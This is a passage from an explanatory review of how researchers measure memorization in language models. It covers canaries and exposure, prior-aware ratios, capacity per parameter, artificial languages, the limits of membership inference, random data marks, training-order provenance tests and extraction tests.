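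Near-duplicates account for only part of the drop from 40 percent to 1 percent, because a filter that strict also deletes other lists and other uses of the same template. The 40 percent may also be specific to the openings of documents, and the figure might be different for passages from the middle of a novel. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the search for memorized sequences on OLMo 2 1B, again using the first 50 tokens of each document, and found many licence notices and other boilerplate.

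A model can learn to reproduce a text from near-duplicates that look very little like it. Liu and colleagues took texts too recent to be in Gemma 2's training data and fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 corrupted versions of each. In one setting, they replaced about half of the tokens at random. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could then reproduce the original exactly, although the fine-tuning data contained no long run of words from it.

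### Which of these still count as memorization

All of these causes can produce extractable memorization if the text is in the training data. Counterfactual memorization can depend on how much text the evaluator removes. The table gives the value expected for a typical suffix of each kind.

| Cause of the low loss | Only this document removed | All copies and near-duplicates of the suffix removed |
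|---|---|---|
| Common phrase or name | about 0 | high |
| Unfinished word | about 0, unless the word is very rare | depends on how unusual the word is |
| Template | about 0 | low, because other uses teach the wording |
| Counting or repetition | about 0 | about 0 |
| In-context copying | about 0 | about 0 |
| Near-duplicates | about 0 | high |

Near-duplicates therefore differ from counting as an explanation, because the model still stored the passage, even though it did not need this copy to do so. A publisher who wants to know whether a model can reproduce a novel hardly needs to know which of 50 pirated copies it learned from, but the source matters a great deal for a claim that the model trained on one particular website. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes work that counts patching together partly overlapping texts as a form of memorization in its own right.

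In *The archai of palimpsestic memorization*, Potts (2026) argues that memorization comes in degrees, and compares a model to someone learning rhyming lyrics, who may need to memorize only a few keywords because the rest follows from the context. Panwar, Weiss and colleagues (2025), in *For Better or for Worse, Transformers Seek Patterns for Memorization*, found that memorization over repeated training appears to be driven by pattern recognition, much like generalization. If so, many passages will be partly memorized and partly worked out, and it will be hard to separate the two. Even on a loose definition of memorization, it would be odd to say that a model has memorized a list of random tokens because it can copy the list from its prompt.

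### What researchers found when they read the sequences

Huang and colleagues wanted to know whether a model can memorize a text after seeing it once. They sampled a million sequences from Pythia's deduplicated training data and found about 9,000 in which Pythia 6.9B, given at most 32 tokens, produced the next 32 or more exactly. For 2,500 of these, they estimated how common each was by searching for a 16-token piece of it in about a tenth of the training data. For 94 percent, the estimate was at least one occurrence per 5 million training examples, or about 20 in the whole dataset. They read the remaining 6 percent, about 150 sequences, and sorted them by hand.

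| Type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | the pair of Java methods |
| Variation in spacing, punctuation or wording | 21% | a psalm with unusual verse formatting |
| Inductive pattern (counting or repeating) | 17% | the table of rising numbers |
| Composition of frequent patterns | 8% | drug combinations, each with its abbreviation |

Huang and colleagues conclude that memorization from a single exposure is probably an illusion in these cases, and their training experiments support this. The annotation supports that conclusion better than the broader one that the model had memorized nothing. The 21 percent are the clearest exception. Given "Thou shalt tread upon the lion and adder: the young", the model continued with the rest of the verse and the beginning of the next. The search missed other copies because their text differed slightly, but the model had surely memorized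 the psalm from many exposures during training.

For some sequences, including the list of medical abbreviations, an earlier checkpoint could already produce the text or a close variant. A close variant is weaker evidence than an exact match, because the model may have learned the remaining differences later. Huang and colleagues don't say how many sequences passed this check. The percentages in the table describe what the texts look like, so they don't show how the model produced each one.

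Prashanth and colleagues studied far more sequences and sorted them by much simpler rules. They used a public list of every sequence in the Pile for which a deduplicated Pythia model, given 32 tokens, produces the next 32 exactly. They call a sequence recitation if the Pile contains more than five copies of it, reconstruction if it follows a counting or repeating pattern, and recollection if it is rare and follows neither pattern.

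| Category | Pythia 70M | Pythia 12B | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recitation | 362,550 | 1,566,369 | 4.3 times |
| Reconstruction | 30,430 | 55,114 | 1.8 times |
| Recollection | 18,468 | 249,733 | 13.5 times |

Reconstruction grew least, which suggests that even the smallest model could already continue most simple patterns. Recollection grew fastest, so larger models reproduce many more rare texts. By these counts, the 12-billion-parameter model's completions were 84 percent recitation, 3 percent reconstruction and 13 percent recollection. (The paper prints 4.10 percent for reconstruction and 11.34 percent for recollection, which don't match its own counts. The sudden late rise in reconstruction that it reports disappears if one uses the counts.)

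The 3 percent is far below the 71 percent that Huang and colleagues attributed to templates and inductive patterns, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Huang and colleagues looked only at rare sequences, and Prashanth and colleagues' rule for reconstruction covers only repeated text and numbers that rise in equal steps. Most other templates are counted as recollection. Examples of recollection include Bible verses, legal passages, and code that defines "mode_custom_5" and then "mode_custom_6", each with the same short body. Prashanth and colleagues acknowledge that recollected code consists largely of templates, so the 13 percent overstates how often the model remembered a text from a few exposures. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) has since revised the categories with the help of a trained classifier.

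Prashanth and colleagues also compared the loss on sequences the model reproduced with the loss on those it did not. The reproduced sequences had clearly lower perplexity on average, but the distributions overlapped. Potts notes that many of the sequences the model did not reproduce also had high probability. Some of these may be near misses, like the 50-token suffix that greedy decoding got wrong at a single position.

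Perplexity separated the two groups best for sequences with six duplicates and barely separated them for heavily duplicated ones. Low loss is therefore stronger evidence of memorization for a rare text than for a widely copied one, such as a licence notice. Outside the reconstruction category, the model was also more likely to reproduce a sequence if the prompt was hard to predict. Prashanth and colleagues suggest that an unusual prompt often has only one continuation in the training data and so identifies that continuation, while a predictable prompt may be the start of a common template.

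### Dividing by how common the suffix is

The metric that Tiwari and colleagues propose, prior-aware memorization, turns the link between prefix and suffix into a score:

ratio = P(s | p) / P(s)

P(s | p) is the probability that the model generates suffix s after its own prefix p, and P(s) is the average probability of s after prefixes drawn at random from the training data. The ratio P(s | p) / P(s) is near 1 when s is likely after any prefix and large when s is likely only after p. A sequence counts as memorized if P(s | p) exceeds a threshold m and the ratio exceeds a threshold n.

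Nobody can average over every possible prefix, so Tiwari and colleagues draw c prefixes q₁ to q_c and use

estimate of P(s) = [P(s | q₁) + P(s | q₂) + … + P(s | q_c)] / c

The large experiments set c to 5,000 and repeat the procedure five times. The method needs only the finished model and a sample of its training data, so it takes far less compute than retraining. The estimate is correct on average, and its variance is at most 1/(4c). For rare suffixes, however, that bound allows errors much larger than P(s) itself. Suppose one prefix in 100,000 leads to s with a probability of 0.5, and the others almost never do. The true P(s) is then 5 × 10⁻⁶, but a sample of 5,000 prefixes has a 95 percent chance of missing all the relevant ones, which makes the estimate far too low and the ratio far too high.

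#### How well it tracks counterfactual memorization

To check the metric, Tiwari and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They chose 50 prefix–suffix pairs whose suffixes were names, ranging from "United States of America", which occurs about 500 times, to "Starlicide", which occurs once. For each pair, they trained a model on data with that exact combination removed but other uses of the name left in place. The logarithm of the ratio had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorization.

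That is a decent result for a method that needs so little compute, but it somewhat overstates how well the metric works. Both measures start from log P(s | p) and differ only in what they subtract from it, so they would probably correlate to some degree even if P(s) were a poor substitute for the retrained model. The test also doesn't cover counting or long templates, because all 50 suffixes were names.

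#### The 55 to 90 percent

Tiwari and colleagues then applied the metric to Llama and OPT, two families of models with up to 13 billion parameters. They set m at 0.01 for four-token names and 0.0001 for 50-token suffixes. With the largest models, between 55 and 90 percent of the sequences that passed this first threshold failed the second, and names had the highest failure rate. In a separate set of sequences that occur only once each in the Pile, about 40 percent failed.

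These percentages depend on n, which Tiwari and colleagues set to the average ratio for a handful of phrases they regard as common. One phrase consists of the prefix "Please let me know if" and the suffix "you have any questions". The suffix is far more likely after this prefix than after a random piece of web text, so the phrase should itself have a high ratio. A sequence that fails the test therefore has a lower ratio than the average for these phrases, but its suffix may still be unlikely after most other prefixes. For four-token names, the number of sequences that passed stayed stable until the researchers cut n by more than half. For 50-token suffixes, between 4 and 29 sequences passed at every value of n they tried.

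The printed scores are also puzzling. "Leon Jaworski" after "special prosecutor" gets 3.0. If P(s | p) was above 0.01, as the first threshold requires, the model would have to continue random web text with "Leon Jaworski" at least once in every 300 attempts. That is hard to believe, so the scores may be on another scale. The general finding, that many extractable sequences have common suffixes, fits what Huang and colleagues saw by reading them, but the exact percentages deserve less trust.

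#### A counting sequence

The ratio is meant to catch suffixes that are common everywhere. A counting sequence shows what happens when the suffix is rare but the prefix determines it. Take the list from 181 to 202 and use the numbers up to 191 as the prefix. Suppose the suffix has 20 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.99, so that P(s | p) is 0.82. Almost no other text leads to "192 193 194" and so on. If one prefix in a million is a list that has just reached 191, and the rest contribute nothing, then P(s) is 0.82 × 10⁻⁶ and

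ratio = 0.82 / (0.82 × 10⁻⁶) = 1,000,000

A model trained without this list would count just as well, so the list's counterfactual memorization is about zero. The metric would still flag it as strongly memorized unless n were above a million. A sample of 5,000 prefixes would probably contain no list that had reached 191, which would raise the estimated ratio further.

In-context copying can cause the same error. The highest-scoring name that Tiwari and colleagues print is "South Atlantic Sea Zone", with a score of 4,052. They note that a web search for the sequence returns a single result, which suggests that it is rare. But the prompt already contains "Sea Zone", so the model could have copied half of the name from there.

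## Text whose expected loss is known in advance

Most of the methods so far estimate how well a model would have predicted a text without training on it, and the counting list shows how wrong that estimate can be. A researcher who designs the text can calculate this baseline instead. For example, if the text is nine digits from a random number generator, other documents contain no information about them. The lowest expected loss for a model that has not trained on those digits is therefore 2.30 nats per digit, which it gets by giving each possible digit a probability of 1/10.

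The model may do better on one particular number by luck, but the chance of this is strictly limited. Its probabilities for all one billion nine-digit numbers add up to at most 1, so at most 1,000 of them can have a probability of 1/1,000 or more. The generator has at most a one-in-a-million chance of picking one of those. A probability of 1/1,000 for the chosen number is therefore very hard to explain by luck, even though the loss is 0.77 nats per digit, well above zero.

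### Canaries and exposure

Researchers call a random text that they plant in training data a canary, after the birds that warned miners of gas. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, planted the sentence "The random number is 281265017" in 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a small language model on the result. They then measured the model's loss on the same sentence with every possible nine-digit number. These four numbers had the lowest loss, given here as a total for the sentence in bits (1 bit is 0.69 nats):

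| Number | Total loss (bits) |
|---|---|
| 281265017 | 14.63 |
| 281265117 | 18.56 |
| 281265011 | 19.01 |
| 286265117 | 20.65 |

The planted number ranked first, with about 15 times the probability of the runner-up. The next three candidates differ from it in only one or two digits, so the model seems to have learned roughly what the number looks like as well as the number itself. But if the nine digits account for all 14.63 bits, the loss is 1.13 nats per digit, which is too high for a search for near-zero loss to have found the number.

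To turn a rank into a measure of memorization, suppose someone wants to guess the number. Without the model, they need half a billion guesses on average. With the model, they can try the candidates in order of loss, so the number of guesses equals the rank of the true number. The model reduces the work by a factor of (number of candidates ÷ 2) ÷ rank. Carlini and colleagues take the base-2 logarithm of this factor and drop the constant −1 that comes from halving, which leaves

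exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

For a nine-digit number, log₂(1,000,000,000) is 29.9.

| Rank | Exposure | Chance of ranking this high without training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 − 0 = 29.9 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 29.9 − 10.0 = 19.9 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 500,000,000 | 29.9 − 28.9 = 1.0 | 1 in 2 |

The last column equals 2 to the power of minus the exposure, so each additional bit of exposure halves the chance of getting the result by luck.

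The comparison rules out most other explanations for low loss. The words "The random number is" are the same for every candidate, so it doesn't matter how common they are. Some numbers, such as 123456789, are easy to predict without training on the canary, but a random generator rarely picks one of them. Near-duplicates and in-context copying can't explain the low loss either, as long as the number appears nowhere else in the training data or the prompt. All of this depends on choosing the number at random, so the table can't be used if someone plants a memorable date instead.

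High exposure doesn't mean that the model will output the canary. In the experiment above, the model's top guess for the first digit was 0, but the planted number begins with 2, so greedy decoding would get the first digit wrong. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which plants random codes in training samples, therefore measures recovery separately from exposure. Exposure values are also hard to compare between experiments, because the maximum depends on the number of candidates. Ranking first among 100 candidates gives an exposure of 6.6, while ranking thousandth among a billion gives 19.9.

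Longer canaries have too many candidates to test them all, so researchers test a random sample. If 3 of 10,000 sampled candidates have a loss as low as the canary's, the exposure is about log₂(10,000 ÷ 3) = 11.7. If none do, the sample gives only a rough minimum of 13. Carlini and colleagues therefore fit a curve to the sampled losses and extrapolate. The curve passed a goodness-of-fit test on a million samples, but that is too few to verify its shape at a probability of one in a billion, so very high estimates are less trustworthy than exact ranks.

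They also tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails. They planted canaries, phrases containing random words, between 1 and 10,000 times and trained the model on a billion word sequences. Rare canaries had negligible exposure. Even those planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only about 10, which puts them in the top 0.1 percent of candidates but far from first. In a translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs, a canary inserted once reached a similar exposure, and the model memorized it completely after four insertions.

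### How many bits a model can memorize

The same principle can measure memorization across a whole dataset. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters only on random sequences, each with 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. A random token from this vocabulary contains log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits of information, so a sequence contains 704 bits. A model's total loss in bits is the length to which an ideal compressor could shrink the text using the model's predictions. If a trained model's loss on a sequence is 500 bits, it has memorized the other 204, because random sequences have no general pattern it could have learned instead.

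As the researchers enlarged the dataset, the number of memorized bits rose and then levelled off. The maximum averaged 3.51 bits per parameter for models that stored each parameter in 16 bits, and only 3.83 for models that used 32 bits.

One model with 6.86 million parameters memorized 25.1 million bits, enough to store about 36,000 sequences completely. Spread evenly over a million sequences, the same amount of memorization would lower the loss from 7.62 to 7.35 nats per token. Both losses are very high by ordinary standards, but the entire difference between them would be due to memorization.

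The number of bits per parameter varies across models and experiments. It ranged from 2.88 to 3.94 among the 16-bit models with one or two layers. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 to 0.83 in a similar experiment with random labels. Both experiments measure how much a model stored under a particular training procedure, so a model might store more under a better one.

The information content of real text is unknown, so Morris and colleagues had to use a reference model again, with the weaknesses described earlier. They also compared how often their models could complete training passages and held-out passages. When the training set was large enough and carefully deduplicated, the two rates were almost identical, so the training passages the models could still complete came from generalization.

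Limited capacity also helps explain why membership tests do so badly on large models. If a model with 8 billion parameters can store 3.5 bits per parameter and is trained on 15 trillion tokens, it can store an average of 0.0013 nats per training token. The model could still memorize a small part of the data thoroughly, but memorization would barely lower its loss on the average text.

Morris and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts how well a loss threshold identifies training texts, given the model's capacity and the size of its dataset. They tested it on models with 125 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The observed F1 scores (a measure of accuracy for which 0.5 is chance here) were within 0.03 of the predictions of 0.55 and 0.95, but were 0.66 and 0.71 where the formula predicted 0.75. The formula predicts chance performance for models trained on at least 100 tokens per parameter,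 as most modern models are.

### Languages with a known grammar

A model can learn patterns in ordinary language without memorizing any particular sentence. An artificial language can have such patterns too, and its designer can calculate how much they lower a model's loss. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) invented such a language for *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*. It has 60 words, ten in each of six categories called A, B, C, D, E and U. Every sentence has one word from each of the categories A to E, in that order, plus a word from U at the beginning or end.

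A model that knows nothing about the language spreads its probability evenly over all 60⁶ strings of six words, and needs log₂(60⁶) = 35.44 bits for each. A model that knows the grammar perfectly spreads it over only the 2 × 10⁶ grammatical sentences:

log₂(2 × 10⁶) = 20.93 bits

20.93 − 35.44 = −14.51 bits

Learning the grammar can therefore save at most 14.51 bits per sentence. If a model saves more than that on average over many training sentences, it must have learned which sentences were in the training data. A model with uneven predictions can save more than that on a single sentence by chance.

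Memorizing the training data could lower the loss only slightly below what perfect knowledge of the grammar allows. The data contained one million sentences, half of all the possible ones. A model that had memorized exactly this list, and gave each sentence on it the same probability, would need log₂(1,000,000) = 19.93 bits per sentence, one bit less than a model that knew only the grammar. Its loss would be 2.30 nats per word instead of 2.42. That is still far from zero, because the model couldn't tell which of the million sentences was coming next.

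Wang and colleagues trained three small models of different sizes for a million steps. At first, the losses on training and held-out sentences fell together towards the line. In the smallest model, both stayed close to it. In the middle-sized model, the loss on training sentences fell below the line while the loss on held-out sentences rose above it, and this gap grew widest in the largest model. Late in training, the largest model had a lower loss on almost every sampled training sentence than on the held-out sentences used for comparison.

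A result above the line doesn't rule out memorization. A model that has only half learned the grammar might need an average of 25 bits per training sentence and still have memorized some of those sentences. Comparing training sentences with held-out ones helps, because the model's incomplete knowledge of the grammar should affect both groups equally.

### Why one loss threshold does not fit two languages

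In *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) also trained models on artificial languages, but they measured the baseline with a control model trained on the same data without the string being tested. They trained their models for many epochs, or passes over the same data, and compared three rules for deciding when a model has begun to memorize a string.

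| Measure | Memorization begins when the loss on the string falls below |
|---|---|
| Recollection | a fixed threshold, set at 0.2 |
| Counterfactual | the control model's loss at the same epoch |
| Contextual | the lowest loss the control model reaches at any epoch |

The contextual measure is their proposal. Once memorization has begun, its score is

contextual memorization = (lowest control loss − loss with the string) ÷ lowest control loss

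The comparison uses the control model's lowest loss because that loss doesn't keep falling. The control model first gets better at predicting the missing string, as it learns the language, and then gets worse, as it memorizes its own training data. A growing gap between the two models' losses may therefore come partly from the control model getting worse.

Suppose that at epoch 8 the loss on a string is 0.9 in the model trained on it and 1.5 in the control model. The control model's lowest loss was 1.2, at epoch 5. The counterfactual score is (1.5 − 0.9) ÷ 1.5 = 0.40, and the contextual score is (1.2 − 0.9) ÷ 1.2 = 0.25. By the recollection rule, the model hasn't memorized the string. The contextual score can't exceed the counterfactual score, because the control model's lowest loss can't be higher than its loss at any epoch.

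Ghosh and colleagues applied the rules to three strings that occurred with different frequencies in the training data of Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. By the recollection rule, the model memorized the most frequent string first, at epoch 6, then the next at epoch 10 and the rarest at epoch 12. The other two rules gave the opposite order. A frequent string uses grammatical rules that also appear in many other strings, so the control model learns to predict it well, and its loss must fall further to count as evidence of memorization. The order did not reverse in one of the other languages they tested.

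The choice of rule mattered even more when they compared a language with highly varied strings to a more repetitive one. At the epoch when the model performed best on new strings, the threshold of 0.2 flagged no training strings in the varied language and nearly all of them in the repetitive one. The contextual and counterfactual rules counted nearly all the strings in the varied language as memorized, but only a sizeable subset of those in the repetitive one.

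No other threshold would solve this problem. In the varied language, many continuations are possible, so a loss well above 0.2 can still be too low for knowledge of the language to explain. In the repetitive language, a model can get below 0.2 on many strings without having trained on them. Raising the threshold to catch memorization in the varied language would produce even more false positives in the repetitive one.

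The contextual measure normally requires a separate control model for each string. To save computation, Ghosh and colleagues replaced the control model's loss with the loss on an unseen string of about the same frequency. This worked well in their artificial languages, where equally frequent strings were about equally hard to learn. Two web pages that each appear once may differ greatly in difficulty, so matching ordinary text by frequency alone would not be enough.

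### Why a membership test is not a proof

A publisher who accuses a company of training on an article can't redesign the article afterwards. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that ordinary membership inference can't settle such a dispute. To convince a court, the publisher needs to show that the test has a low false-positive rate, meaning that it would rarely flag this article if the model had not trained on it. Measuring that rate directly would require retraining the model many times without the article, but an outsider doesn't know the rest of the training data and couldn't afford the retraining.

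Researchers usually estimate a test's false alarm rate by running it on other texts that the model can't have seen. But the rate on those texts may differ from the rate on the text in question. Suppose half of all models trained without a certain poem would give it a loss of 0 and the other half a loss of 1, while every other unseen text always gets a loss of 1. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 would wrongly flag the poem half the time but make no errors on the other texts.

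Texts from after the model's training cutoff also differ from earlier texts in topic and style, as they do in the WikiMIA benchmark. Comparing texts from just before and just after the cutoff reduces this difference, but it can't help with an article published years earlier. The stated cutoff may be wrong, or the company may have collected that source long before the cutoff. In that case neither group was in the training data.

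Another proposal is to compare the published text with unpublished drafts, which the model can't have seen. Zhang and colleagues illustrate a problem with this by imagining that J. K. Rowling drew Harry Potter's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the book would still predict the published text better than the Leo Osborne version, because Wikipedia has many pages about Harry Potter. Publishing the book changed the rest of the training data, so the unused version is no longer a fair comparison.

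Their argument is about proving, with a guaranteed error rate, that a model whose training data is secret was trained on a given text. They accept membership tests for research where the training data is known and for selecting candidates to check more closely.

### Marks chosen at random

Randomness makes it possible to bound the false-positive rate without retraining anything. Suppose a news site picks one of N possible identifiers at random and hides it in the code of an article's web page. Later, the site ranks all N by the model's loss. Whatever the model is like, at most k of them can be in the top k. If the model's training had nothing to do with which identifier the site picked, then

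false-positive rate ≤ k ÷ N

The rate stays below 1 percent only if the site's identifier ranks in the top 1 percent. This is the exposure calculation again, since k ÷ N equals 2 to the power of minus the exposure.

Zhang and colleagues say the mark must not influence other documents, so they suggest a meaningless string that only a web crawler is likely to read. If another site copies the page with its hidden code, a high rank still shows that the mark reached the training data, but not which site it came from. A low rank doesn't show that the company left the article out, because the company's software may have removed the hidden string or the model may not have memorized it.

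A mark that appears in only one article is easy for a model to miss. Wei (2026), in *Statistically principled measurement of large language models by spiking the training data*, describes a test that repeats the same mark throughout a collection of documents:

1. The owner draws a random string, such as "MPadd*t6Ex", and adds it to the documents before publishing them.
2. After the model comes out, the owner measures its average loss on this string in the documents.
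3. The owner draws many other strings in the same way and measures the loss with each of them in its place.
4. The p-value is the share of these strings with a lower loss than the published one.

If the model never trained on the marked documents, the published string is another random draw, and its loss should look like the rest. The owner can decide in advance to accept only p-values below 0.01, which limits false accusations to 1 percent. The number of comparison strings limits how small the p-value can be. If the published string has a lower loss than all 1,000 alternatives, the owner can claim a p-value of about 0.001. Anything smaller requires an assumption about the shape of the loss distribution, and in that case Wei reports how many standard deviations the string's loss is from the average.

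Zhang and colleagues extend the argument to a model that outputs a long passage word for word. If a prompt has U plausible continuations, about equally likely, and the accuser tries P prompts, the chance of a false accusation is at most roughly P ÷ U. The prompt "1 2 3 4" has only one plausible continuation, so a correct answer is not evidence of memorization. For the opening of a news report, U may be enormous. Unlike the bound for random marks, this bound depends on a judgement about which continuations were plausible.

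### Randomness that is already there

Sometimes the randomness is already in the data. Wei cites a test that uses the order of the questions in a published benchmark. Ten questions can appear in 3,628,800 different orders. If the publisher shuffled them, a model that never trained on the file should have a lower loss on the published order than on other orders only by chance. An evaluator can compare the loss on the whole list in the published order with the loss in many random orders. The difficulty of the questions doesn't matter, because every version contains the same ones. The test won't work if the publisher arranged the questions by topic, and it may miss a model that trained on them in a different order.

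The random division of the Pile into training and test sets also works as an experiment. The training set repeats some sources, including Wikipedia, up to three times. For each source, Wei compared Pythia 6.9B's Min-K% scores on up to 1,000 training documents and up to 1,000 test documents. The average scores were similar, even for the repeated sources. Because the split was random, this is good evidence that a few exposures had little effect on the average document's score.

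The most sensitive of these tests uses the order of a model's training data. Loss on a text drops soon after the model trains on it and then gradually rises again, so recent texts should have slightly lower loss than older ones. Potts shows this in a checkpoint saved after 80,000 steps. Among batches already used in training, loss was lowest on the one from step 75,000, followed by those from steps 50,000, 25,000 and 5,000. A model trained on a different sequence of examples showed no such pattern.

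*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this pattern to test whether one model derives from another. The test measures the suspect model's loss on texts from the original model's training data, then correlates those losses with the order of the texts in training. If the developer shuffled the data, boilerplate and other easy texts are spread randomly through training, so only chance could produce a correlation in an independent model.

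The correlations were small, mostly between 0.001 and 0.1 in absolute value, but the researchers could use up to a million sequences. With 1,000 sequences, a correlation of at least 0.01 would arise by chance about 4 times in 10. With a million, the probability would be around 10⁻²³. Subtracting the loss of an unrelated reference model cut the number of sequences they needed to about a tenth.

They tested over 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, and the p-values were at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. They also found that a Pythia model researchers often use, described as trained on the deduplicated Pile, seems to have been trained on the original version instead (with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰).

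Such a p-value is strong evidence that the model, or one it derives from, was trained on that data in that order. It is not strong evidence about any single text, because with a correlation of 0.01, training order accounts for only about 0.01 percent of the variation in how the losses rank. A developer could therefore be certain that a model had trained on a dataset without being able to identify any passage it had memorized.

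### Who can use these tests

Most of these designs require control over the text before training or detailed records of the training data. Someone who wrote an unmarked article in 2015 has neither. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers who want to keep their data private could disclose the order of only part of it, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that outsiders could check the result.

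Another limitation of canaries is that random digits are unlike most training text. Carlini and colleagues recommend very unusual canaries for estimating the worst case and more natural ones for typical behaviour. A model's exposure to a planted number therefore can't be converted into a probability that the model has memorized a novel.

Wei proposes that developers plant ordinary texts at random as part of normal training. Wei also helped to build the Hubble models, whose training data included book passages, biographies and test questions inserted different numbers of times. The texts randomly left out provide a fair baseline for those included. The largest model has 8 billion parameters. Memorization was weaker after training on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion when the number of copies was the same.

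## Extraction tests and the comparison they need

Most training text, such as novels and private emails, contains no planted marks, but an evaluator can still test whether a model can output it. Parties to copyright lawsuits now often cite the results of these tests. Models also complete counting sequences and stock phrases without having memorized a particular document, so reproducing a long passage word for word does not by itself prove memorization. As with low loss, the evaluator needs to compare the result with how well the model does on similar text from outside its training data.

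### Greedy completion and generation probability

The most common extraction test is greedy completion. The evaluator prompts the model with a prefix from the training data and checks whether greedy decoding produces the exact suffix. The suffix is usually 50 tokens long, which Carlini and colleagues found to be about 25 words in GPT-Neo's training data.

Probabilistic extraction instead calculates the probability that the model generates the suffix. This probability equals exp(−ℓ × mean loss), so ranking suffixes of the same length by probability gives the same order as ranking them by loss. Probabilistic extraction therefore measures loss in another form, and it can mislead for the same reasons that low loss can.

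Greedy completion keeps only one bit of this information, which is whether every correct token ranked first. Two invented 50-token suffixes illustrate how much that leaves out:

| Token probabilities | Mean loss | Generation probability | Greedy completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 tokens have 0.3 and rank first | 1.20 | 7 × 10⁻²⁷ | succeeds |
| 49 tokens have 0.999; one has 0.45 and ranks second | 0.017 | 0.43 | fails |

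The first suffix is an extreme case, but it shows that a suffix can pass the greedy test without having a low loss. The greedy test would miss the second suffix, even though it would appear in nearly half of all sampled outputs.

### Near-verbatim matches

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* gives an example from *The Great Gatsby* in which Llama 1 13B has a 14.3 percent chance of producing a 50-token suffix exactly. The model's greedy continuation differs slightly from the book and has a probability of 14.8 percent, so a greedy test for exact matches misses the suffix. A third version, also close to the original, has a probability of 6.7 percent. Few readers would care which of the three the model produced, and their combined probability is 35.8 percent.

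Near-verbatim extraction adds up the probabilities of all continuations within a chosen edit distance of the original. There are too many to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than 10¹² sequences differ from a 50-token suffix in at most two positions. Estimating the total by sampling is also slow. If the near-verbatim versions have a combined probability of 1 percent, it takes about 300 samples to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one. Reliably estimating a probability of 0.1 percent takes about 100,000 samples.

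The paper uses a form of beam search instead. At each step, the program extends each of 20 partial continuations with its 40 most probable next tokens, then keeps the 20 most probable of the resulting 800. After the last step, it adds up the probabilities of the continuations that are close enough to the original. The search takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples, but it misses some close continuations, so the total is a lower bound on their combined probability.

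On Wikipedia text, 2.57 percent of sequences were extractable from OLMo 2 32B when near-verbatim versions counted, compared with 1.42 percent when only exact matches counted. In some cases the exact suffix had a probability of zero, while its near-verbatim versions had a combined probability of over 85 percent. A misprint in the tested copy could cause this if the misprinted token ranks outside the model's top 40. An evaluator who checked only the exact text's probability would miss such a passage.

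### Prompts that supply the answer

Any text becomes easy to "extract" if the prompt contains it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct to repeat the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia entries. It exactly repeated 70.1 percent of 3,000 texts from its training data and 70.6 percent of 3,000 texts from after its training cutoff, so the high rate on training data doesn't show memorization. The 2020 study of GPT-2 noted that its definition of extraction allowed such prompts, and avoided the problem by using only short ones.

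Adversarial compression, which Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed in 2024, is a more serious method with a related weakness. A program searches for any prompt, usually gibberish, that makes the model output a target text. The score is

adversarial compression ratio = tokens in the target ÷ tokens in the prompt

The test counts a ratio above 1 as memorization, on the reasoning that a prompt shorter than the target can't simply contain the whole target. The program searches by changing the prompt to make the target's loss as low as possible, so this test also relies on measuring loss.

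Cooper and colleagues tried the method on Llama 2 13B. For the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky's 17-token line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", they found a 14-token prompt, a ratio of 1.21. But they also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark by the basketball player Jalen Brunson, a ratio of 1.05. Brunson made the remark in 2026, long after the model's training. The prompt reused several words from the remark, including "worst" and "possible scenario", which the method allows.

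The Brunson result is only one example, and it comes from a modified version of the test. In 11 of 16 runs, the original code accepted prompts that did not produce the target under greedy decoding. Cooper and colleagues therefore required a mean loss of at most 0.105 nats per token instead, which a 23-token target can meet with a generation probability of only 9 percent. Schwarzschild and colleagues had run controls on random strings and recent news and never found a prompt shorter than the target, but they used only Pythia models, not the models behind their main results. A ratio above 1 is weak evidence until someone measures how often the original method wrongly flags recent quotations as memorized.

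### Taking the threshold from non-members

Carlini and colleagues made an early attempt at such a control by comparing GPT-Neo with GPT-2. The comparison also addressed the worry that larger models merely predict better. GPT-Neo completed more passages as it grew, by 19 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, while larger GPT-2 models did no better than smaller ones on the same passages. Cooper and colleagues don't need a second model because they keep the model the same and change the text.

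Their method is a conformal test, a statistical test that uses only the ranking of scores and assumes nothing about their distribution. It has five steps:

1. Collect N controls, which are matched non-members chosen in the same way as the candidates.
2. Before looking at any scores, fix the prompts, the scoring method and the highest acceptable false-positive rate, α.
3. Score every control and sort the scores from highest to lowest.
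4. Calculate K = α × (N + 1), rounded down, and use the K-th highest control score as the threshold.
5. Claim that the model memorized a candidate only if its score is strictly above the threshold.

Suppose the candidates are three match reports from a local newspaper's website, and the controls are nine reports the newspaper published after the model's training cutoff. The score is the probability that the model generates a 50-token suffix.

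| Text | Generation probability | Mean loss | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 0.5 | 0.014 | 0.1 |
| Control 1 | 0.03 | 0.070 | |
| Candidate B | 0.001 | 0.138 | 0.2 |
| Control 2 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.203 | |
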